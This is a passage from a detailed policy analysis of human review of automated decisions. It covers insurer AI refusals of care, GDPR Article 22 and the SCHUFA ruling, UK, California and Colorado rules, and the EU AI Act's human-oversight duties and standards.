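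UnitedHealth already maintains that its physicians made the decisions about Mr Lokken's care, so a promise of clinical review wouldn't have settled that dispute. Mello and colleagues worry about this situation, which they call a "toothless" human in the loop. A reviewer may lack time, feel pressure to follow the software, or rely on a summary that the AI wrote. If that summary leaves out the surgeon's explanation, even a conscientious doctor who reads all of it could refuse the operation.

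They also criticise the software itself. Tools that assess when a patient can leave rehabilitation rarely have data on whether anyone can help at home. Tools that learn from an insurer's past decisions may reproduce its past mistakes, because they treat each old refusal as correct.

They propose that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI-written summary or an AI recommendation to refuse. Regulators would require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they used them and what the results were. None of the 2026 laws on refusals of care in Washington, Iowa, Alabama, Colorado, Georgia or Utah expressly bans AI summaries. Florida's requirement of independent analysis would have come closest to such a ban.

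Mello and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a drawback. A patient with a chronic illness may have hundreds of pages of records, and a reviewer without a summary will work more slowly and may overlook something too. Attestation also enforces the rule only weakly, as Alabama's law illustrates. The proposal would still remove a conflict of interest, because the company that saves money by refusing care can now also choose the software that selects the evidence.

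Neither side has published conclusive evidence of how often review fails. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61 percent of physicians were concerned that AI was increasing refusals, but that measures their opinion, not the number of refusals. Insurers have the relevant data, but Mello told Stanford Health Policy that they haven't shared it.

Washington now requires its larger insurers to report each year, starting by October 1, 2026, the percentage of their refusals that AI "aided". The act doesn't define "aided" or expressly tell the commissioner to publish the percentage. The figure would be more useful if insurers also had to report how often appeals overturned those refusals and how often they overturned refusals made without AI.

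### The federal effort to override state AI laws

State protections could also disappear if Congress overrode them. Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules and set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court. In a framework published in 2026, the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws.

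KFF warns that such a law could nullify state rules on AI in coverage decisions. The framework would still let states enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, but it is unclear whether these include rules on refusals of care. Supporters want one national standard instead of many, and an insurer operating in Iowa, Georgia and Utah will face three different tests from January. But for plans outside Medicare Advantage, there is no comparable federal rule to replace state laws that are nullified.

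The November 2026 elections made a broad federal override of state laws less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three major federal proposals on advanced AI would override stronger state laws. Those proposals concern AI developers, not health insurers, so they would not replace the state rules or help people in self-insured plans.

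The wording of a state law may matter if Congress eventually acts. Washington's sentence reserving refusals to licensed professionals doesn't mention AI, so the state could defend it as ordinary insurance regulation. The ban on using AI as the "sole means" of refusing care, two sentences later, would be much easier to challenge.

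## When does the law treat an automated decision as a person's decision?

The health insurance rules require a clinician to take part in certain refusals. Data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California instead give people extra rights when software makes an important decision about them, unless a person was genuinely involved. A new Colorado law can apply even if a person made the final decision.

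Suppose a bank's software scores everyone who applies for a personal loan. A loan officer sees each score before deciding and follows it in 98 of 100 cases. Whether the law treats a refusal as the officer's decision or an automated one depends on where the applicant lives.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that works without human intervention. A streaming service's automatic choice of the next song has no comparable effect.

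A company can make such decisions on only three grounds:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and explain the logic involved. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

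Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee genuinely decides each application, a refused applicant can't use Article 22 to demand that someone else look at it. The applicant can still see and correct their personal data, because those rights apply to all decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR doesn't define "solely". Data protection authorities look for a reviewer who can really influence the result. They reject a literal reading, under which one click by an employee would take a decision outside Article 22. Dutch judges also rejected that reading in a case brought by Uber drivers.

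### The *SCHUFA* judgment

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

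The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court considered three conditions in turn.

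1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the term, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the term is broad enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. *It must be based solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software evaluated people automatically, which the GDPR calls profiling, and nobody disputed this. The court did not ask at this step what the lender's employees did with the score.
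3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The lender's behavior mattered here. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

SCHUFA's scoring can still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee acts on the score. If the employee nearly always refuses a loan when the score is low, this helps to show that the score itself was the decision.

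The court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could describe its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22. The applicant would have no right to have SCHUFA explain its automated decision-making, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three grounds before it produces the score. The court didn't decide whether SCHUFA had one, and left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German provision on scoring was a sufficient legal basis. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, partly because that provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The UK law firm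 TLT also found it unclear whether any of the exceptions applied to SCHUFA.

### What *SCHUFA* left open

The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and the phrase's practical meaning is still uncertain, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The loan officer's 98 percent agreement rate doesn't settle the question either, because the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned only low scores.

Suppose the software recommends refusing 20 of the 100 applicants. If the officer approves two of those 20 and otherwise follows the software, a low score leads to refusal 90 percent of the time. If the officer instead refuses all 20, plus two applicants with good scores, a low score leads to refusal every time. The officer agrees with the software 98 percent of the time in both cases, but the second fits "almost all cases" better.

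It is also unclear how the judgment applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The CJEU's reasoning about a gap in protection concerned a situation with three parties, and it is weaker here because the bank can explain the score to the applicant. A court could still treat the bank's score as a decision, given how broadly the CJEU defined the term. It could also look only at the final refusal and ask whether the officer was really involved.

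The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The new text would set out when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds would remain, but a bank could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. That would help online lenders, because under a strict reading of the current text, automation isn't "necessary" if a person could make the decision.

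Under the proposal, people would keep the right to human intervention. The proposal also keeps the word "solely" without specifying how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article, so it wouldn't resolve the loan officer's case. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council agree on it.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

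The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so an officer who has little information besides the score will find it harder to show meaningful involvement.

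The Act relaxed the rules on when companies may automate decisions. A British bank no longer needs the applicant's explicit consent, a legal authorization or proof that automation is necessary for the contract. It can rely on its legitimate interests, a general ground that requires it to weigh those interests against the applicant's. It cannot rely on the separate list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, which don't require that weighing.

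Tighter restrictions remain for significant decisions that use sensitive data. A company can fully automate such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law makes the decision necessary or permits it.

Whenever a company makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Being classed as "solely automated" is therefore less of a problem for a British bank, which will usually just have to provide these four safeguards, than for a French bank, which may have broken the law by automating at all.

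The Information Commissioner's established guidance distinguishes a person who reviews a decision before it takes effect, with discretion to change it, from one who simply applies the system's decision. A token gesture doesn't count as meaningful involvement. After Parliament passed the Act, the Commissioner's office announced that it would update this guidance and prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could make the test easier or harder to pass without a new Act.

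The CJEU decided *SCHUFA* after Brexit, so UK courts can take it into account but don't have to follow it. A British credit agency can't be sure whether a court would treat its scores as decisions.

### California's three-part test

California's rules come from regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027. They cover *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that software "substantially replaces" human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

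- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The loan officer would fail the first part if they saw a score of 640 but didn't know what it predicted. An officer who understood the score but never opened the applicant's file would fail the second. An officer who studied everything carefully but needed a manager's permission to depart from the score would fail the third.

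If human involvement is missing, the business must notify people before using the technology and give them access to information about how it produced the output. It must also let them opt out in favor of another process, unless it offers them an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. There are also exceptions for some uses, including certain hiring and admissions tools that assess a candidate's ability without unlawful discrimination.

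If a person properly reviews the output before each decision, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Without that review, a business that has a person hear appeals afterwards can still avoid having to run a separate process for everyone who opts out.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, a company is exempt from the rules if it has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, processes the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and doesn't earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

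The regulations list lending as a significant decision, but the underlying act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The exemption includes most of what people give a bank when they apply for a personal loan, so many people refused loans in California won't be able to use these rules, even if no human saw their application. The three-part test will matter more for decisions that don't involve exempt financial data, such as those about jobs and housing.

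### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new law covers lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, but exempts many insurers and health care organizations. Unlike California's rules, it applies to businesses of any size and to nonprofits.

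Colorado's AI law applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, emphasizes that a person's involvement doesn't automatically exempt the decision. The firm reasons that most scores will materially influence decisions, since a company would have little reason to buy a tool that made no difference.

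A bank covered by the law must tell applicants that it uses the technology. If it refuses a loan, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
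- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Colorado's definition is more demanding than California's, but it sets standards for the person who reconsiders a refusal, while California's applies to what the officer did before refusing.

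### How thorough Colorado's second review must be

The Colorado Department of Law has written rules to fill in the details. Its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), called for a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision and wasn't a subordinate of the person who had, whenever feasible. Under the draft, senior managers couldn't steer the reviewer, and automated technology couldn't assist. The company had 45 days to complete the review and send a response with reasons specific to the applicant's evidence.

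One example in that draft shows how limited a review could be. A shop's software refuses a customer's application for a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the required threshold. According to the draft, the reviewer doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence.

The example is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. Checking whether the software applied its threshold correctly is a review of the software, and it does not help a customer who wants to argue that the threshold makes no sense in their case. The department may have wanted to spare shops a full investigation of every small credit application, but the words "commercially reasonable" already allow a lighter review.

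The draft was stricter about housing. When a landlord used software to decide not to renew a tenant's lease, it would presume that review was commercially reasonable because housing is a basic human need. If the software had counted rental violations that the tenant had already been cleared of, checking that it worked as designed would be pointless, so the reviewer would have to consider the tenant's new evidence.

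The department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on November 19. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules list factors for deciding whether review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to provide a review must support that choice with specific evidence. A bank would find it easier to justify declining a review for a $500 credit limit than for a mortgage.

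Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a refused applicant can't sue under it. Until 2030, a company can usually avoid enforcement by correcting a violation within 60 days of a warning, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could further delay enforcement or prevent it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about December 17, to ask a federal court to block the law. Under an existing court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Companies still have to prepare for January 1, because xAI might not make the request.

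### The loan officer under four sets of rules

The table compares two officers who both follow the score in 98 of 100 cases. One reads every file, understands the score and is free to depart from it. The other confirms nearly every score without opening the file. For California, the table covers the case where the applicants' data is not exempt.

| Place | Officer who reads every file | Officer who rarely opens one |
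|---|---|---|
| EU | The refusal is probably outside Article 22, though an outside agency's score may itself be an automated decision. | The refusal is probably solely automated, so the bank needs one of three grounds. With a contract or consent, it must offer human intervention. |
| UK | The bank probably doesn't owe the four safeguards. | The bank can usually automate the decision but must provide the four safeguards. |
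| California | The rules on automated decisions don't apply. | The bank must give notice and offer an opt-out or a human appeal. |
| Colorado | The law probably applies, because the score probably influenced the decision. | The law applies, and a refused applicant can ask for a proper review. |

In the first three places, the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the result. An officer may agree with an accurate score 98 times because the files support it. Baum and Laux point out that, of two people in the same position, one can form a judgment independently of the system and the other through it. The agreement rate doesn't show which of these an officer is doing, although a very high rate is a good reason to look at how the officer works.

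Colorado's drafters gave more weight to agreement between the score and the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes the interim draft of October 6, under which the state would presume that a score materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it. The company could try to prove otherwise. In one of the draft's examples, the presumption applied to a promotion tool even though the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files. If the adopted rules kept this presumption, the careful loan officer's refusals would be presumed covered whenever they matched the score.

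The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the presumption. Its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that a correlation between an output and a decision doesn't establish causation, and asked for objective signs that a person had stayed meaningfully involved. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing disagreed about cases in which an independent human review reaches the same result as the software. Some supported the presumption, while others wanted the rules to focus on how much the company relied on the software.

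The Chamber is right that an officer's agreement with a score doesn't prove that the score influenced the officer. But the applicant can't prove influence, because only the bank knows how its officers work. It is therefore reasonable to place the burden of proof on the bank, as long as the bank has a realistic way to meet it. For example, officers could record a provisional decision before they see the score. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that a company might fall outside the Colorado law if a person reviews every output alongside the relevant inputs and applies independent judgment. A record made before the officer saw the score would be much better evidence of that judgment than a statement written after an applicant complained.

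### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

If human involvement exempts a decision from the law on automated decisions, a company can save money by adding a reviewer who does very little. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loans a year. A clerk who spends 20 seconds confirming each refusal needs about 56 hours a year, while an officer who spends 15 minutes on each needs 2,500 hours. If the clerk's confirmation counted as human involvement, those 56 hours would free the bank from having to offer appeals and explain its automated decisions.

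Defenders of these laws reply that strict tests prevent this. The clerk fails the second part of California's test by not analyzing other information. The UK test requires involvement to be meaningful, and European authorities interpret "solely" in much the same way. Under these rules as written, paying for the clerk would not reduce the bank's obligations to applicants.

This reply is right about what the law requires, but it depends on someone applying the test. The bank is the first to judge whether its own review is good enough. If it decides so, it doesn't tell applicants that the decision was automated. They then have little reason to suspect that the clerk spent 20 seconds on their application, or to complain. A regulator may find out from the bank's records, but only if it investigates.

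Colorado's law largely avoids this problem because the duty to notify applicants depends on the score's influence, so the bank gains nothing by adding a clerk who always agrees with the software. But it also gains little from careful officers, since it probably owes the same notices however well they work. It might dismiss the officers and keep one trained reviewer for applicants who ask for reconsideration. That would be worse for applicants who don't ask, and the Medicare Advantage figures suggest that most people don't challenge a refusal.

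The UK has made it easier for firms to automate decisions openly. A bank can lawfully refuse loans by software if it provides four safeguards, so it has less to gain from pretending that a clerk decides. It also has less reason to employ people to make the decisions.

In the EU, a nominal reviewer is least useful when the score comes from an outside agency. If a bank clerk approves every refusal based on a low score, this helps to show that the bank draws strongly on the score, which makes the agency's scoring more likely to count as an automated decision. Some duties apply regardless of who makes the final decision. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight.

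California could keep its exemption for genuine review but make it harder to abuse. The state could require any business that claims the exemption to tell people that it used a score and which department reviewed it. Applicants would know enough to ask what the reviewer considered. Companies with real reviewers would have to send an extra notice, but that costs much less than an opt-out process.

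## What do the EU AI Act and technical standards ask of human overseers?

The EU AI Act requires companies to design and staff *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them. These systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of insurance. Unlike most of the rules on automated decisions, these duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer of a system. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a bank that hires staff with the program is a deployer. A bank that builds its own program is both. Article 14 sets out what a provider's system must allow an overseer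 to do, and Article 26 whom the deployer must appoint as overseer. Neither applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page confirms. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems with suitable interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Telling customers to be careful is therefore not enough to comply.

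Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, a company that sells a program for screening engineers should expect some customers to try it on applicants for executive jobs. The aim applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight is an additional safeguard and does not excuse an inaccurate system.

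Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider of hiring software might program it to hold back a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, and instruct the deployer to have a second recruiter check a sample every month.

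Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. Suppose a life insurer's AI proposes premiums and an experienced underwriter oversees it. The underwriter must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works, for instance by knowing that its data included few people over 70 and noticing if their premiums suddenly jump;
- remain aware of automation bias;
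- interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether a score of 0.8 is a probability of death or a position in a ranking;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, by setting a different premium;
- intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state, with waiting applications going to human underwriters and not to automatic refusal.

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less. For the second, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the paragraph doesn't require overseers to resist it. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, even if underwriters stop noticing it after a week.

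Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider two confirmations disproportionate.

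The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who follows the first catches fewer mistakes. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 10 percent of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, both would wrongly confirm about 10 if their mistakes are independent, but 100 if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees. Even two people who never speak to each other may make the same mistake, because a face that fooled the software may also fool both of them.

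### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A bank fails the training requirement if it assigns oversight to a recruiter who has never learned what the applicant scores mean. It probably fails the authority requirement if the recruiter needs a manager's permission to depart from a score.

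"Support" plausibly includes time, although the article doesn't define it. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the article does not expressly forbid employers from punishing overseers who disagree with the system. But a bank would have difficulty showing that its recruiters had real authority if they risked discipline for overriding scores too often.

Deployers may organize their own staff, but they must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the same as for the Act's labeling rule.

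The 2026 amendments relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures that support learning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies in particular. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the training that Article 26 requires.

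### The power to intervene, not approval of every output

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, except under its rule on biometric identification. An overseer must be able to reverse a decision, but the decision can take effect if the overseer does nothing. The biometric rule supports this reading, because its demand for confirmation before any action would be unnecessary if the rest of the article already required it.

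Baum and Laux reach the same conclusion in a different way. They argue that oversight in the legal sense is a form of human *on* the loop. The same person can also be in the loop, but must then judge a process they are helping to run. GDPR Article 22, by contrast, reads more naturally as requiring a human in the loop.

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, notes in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. In one of its examples, a doctor can't approve every small adjustment a smart insulin pump makes overnight, but can set limits on the dose and respond to an alarm. AESIA adds that the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the other checks on the system should be.

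This flexibility could allow very little oversight. Suppose a company receives 50,000 job applications a year and appoints one full-time overseer, who works 1,700 hours. Even if the overseer does nothing else, that leaves about two minutes per application. The overseer will have to rely on samples and on warnings from the system. Warnings based on the system's own uncertainty won't appear when it is confident but wrong, so sampling is the only way to find those errors.

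Paragraph 3 still limits how far a provider can go in this direction. If wrongly rejecting an applicant is serious and the overseer couldn't otherwise notice the error, requiring a recruiter to read each application before a rejection may be the only proportionate measure. The Act initially leaves that judgment to the provider.

### Which insurance systems are high-risk

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI for assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A system that sets a 45-year-old's life insurance premium is therefore high-risk, but one that sets the same person's car insurance premium is not.

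Claims are a notable gap in the entry on insurance. If a private European insurer used a tool like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for rehabilitation, the entry would probably not cover it, because the tool neither assesses an applicant's risk nor sets a premium. A separate entry could apply if a public authority used the tool to decide who is entitled to health care.

Before first using a high-risk pricing system, insurers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing explained in 2024 that this assessment must describe the human oversight measures. Taylor Wessing also listed fraud detection among the high-risk uses that require the assessment, but Annex III excludes detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring.

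If a financial institution is subject to EU rules on internal governance, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the Act's duty to monitor the system. That exception doesn't cover Article 26(2), so an insurer must still appoint competent overseers with authority.

For most other AI in insurance, the main European guidance is an opinion that the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued to national insurance supervisors in August 2025. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, and it creates no new duties.

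EIOPA expects insurers to first assess the risk of each use of AI, including how many customers it affects, how sensitive the data is and how autonomously the system acts. Their controls should then be proportionate to that risk. For human oversight, they should define who is responsible for what, train the staff involved and keep the board ultimately accountable for the use of AI. EIOPA's opinion also gives a role to control functions such as compliance and internal audit.

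EIOPA doesn't expect a person to approve every output. A car insurer could reasonably let software settle small windshield claims and have a claims handler check a sample, but require a person to decide before it rejects a claim for serious injury. A policyholder can't sue an insurer for ignoring EIOPA's opinion, but a national supervisor may ask the insurer to explain how its controls meet the underlying law.

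### The new timetable

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's legislators signed the amending regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the articles were due to apply.

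The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and life insurance pricing;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as a safety component in a lift.

Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, reports both dates, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles.

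The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies would otherwise have had to meet Article 14 without the standard meant to help them do so.

The duties may also become narrower for AI in regulated products. A new provision in Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit certain requirements where product safety law already protects people equally well. The Commission can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer might follow its own industry's rules on design, while the business using the product would still have to appoint a competent overseer.

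Commission guidance has so far concentrated on parts of the Act other than human oversight. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes draft guidelines on transparency and on which systems are high-risk. A July timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026) lists future guidelines on general compliance, risk management and quality management. The Spanish guide covers oversight in more detail, but AESIA wrote it before the amendments and planned to update it.

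### What technical standards add

A technical standard can turn a general duty into specific requirements. For example, Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, and a standard could specify who must have access to that control and how the provider should test it.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight is prEN 18229-1. In December 2025, AESIA described the draft as still under development, and the EU cited the delay in standards again when it amended the Act seven months later.

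Once a standard is final and the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. Drafts don't create this presumption, so a provider who advertises compliance with the draft standard prEN 18229-1 is claiming only to have followed a text that may change. Using the final standard will be voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use it must explain in its technical documentation how else it met the requirements.

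Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system, so conformity with the final standard would be evidence that an overseer can understand, override and stop it. Conformity would not show that the bank using the system had met its own duties under Article 26 to train its recruiters, give them enough time and allow them to disagree.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization manages its AI. Independent auditors can certify that an organization meets them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), notes that the standard is about processes and doesn't specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act.

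An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that an organization has someone responsible for AI, assesses risks and audits itself, but it is little evidence of how well people review AI outputs. Suppose a bank's written procedure requires a recruiter to confirm every shortlist within a day. An auditor may certify the bank because recruiters always met the deadline, even though the recruiters never opened any applications. The certificate may also cover only part of the organization, so a customer or an underwriter should check its stated scope.

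ISO and IEC have also begun work on ISO/IEC 42105, guidance specifically about human oversight, which could help companies choose suitable measures. But guidance contains only recommendations, so organizations could not be certified against it. Following it would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either.

### Turning Article 14 into checks on a recruitment system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment and insurance systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on which questions the provider chooses to ask.

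Buscemi and colleagues drew up a list of 66 ways to verify compliance with the Act. They distinguish *controls*, which establish that a procedure or safeguard exists, from *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. For human oversight they list seven methods:

- confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time;
- assessing whether operators can supervise it and intervene;
- checking that the organization has defined and documented who oversees it;
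- checking that users can give or refuse informed consent;
- reviewing whether users can adjust the system to their preferences;
- confirming that users can switch AI functions on or off;
- ensuring that logs record the system's actions and decisions in a way that reveals tampering.

All seven methods are controls, so a provider could complete the list without measuring whether overseers catch errors. The three methods about consent, preferences and switching functions off concern users' autonomy rather than the overseer's abilities in Article 14. Some of the tests that Buscemi and colleagues list under other headings would be more useful here, such as one that checks whether a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. An overseer needs to know this before relying on the scores.

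They tried their list on a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania. Their evidence for the first method is that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions during development. Article 14 applies when the system is in use, so an assessor would also need to know whether anyone could override it once the trucks were on the road.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), gives more detailed guidance for recruitment software. Researchers from Italian universities and staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo wrote 488 questions for providers of such software, 40 of which concern Article 14. The system they consider extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant matches the job and ranks the applicants. Human recruiters then review the shortlist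 and make the final decision.

One of their first questions is at which stages oversight takes place. If 500 people apply and recruiters see only the software's top 20, they can reject an unsuitable person on the shortlist but can't consider a suitable one ranked 300th. The bank could truthfully claim that a human makes every hiring decision, even though no human looked at the other 480 applicants.

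In the table, the middle column draws on questions from Punzi and colleagues. The last column suggests trials that an assessor could add.

| What Article 14 requires | What an assessor could inspect | What an assessor could try |
|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight during use | A description of who oversees the system and at which stages | Follow a rejected application to see whether anyone could have noticed a mistake |
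| Understanding and monitoring | Training records and the list of anomalies that the system reports | Submit a CV in an unsupported language and see whether the recruiter gets a warning |
| Awareness of automation bias | Design choices, such as showing several alternatives instead of one prediction | Have recruiters assess the same applications with and without the scores |
| Correct interpretation | The explanations that accompany each score | Change the fact that an explanation cites and see whether the score changes |
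| Power to override | Recruiters' permissions and the log of their changes | Move a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist and check that the system keeps the change |
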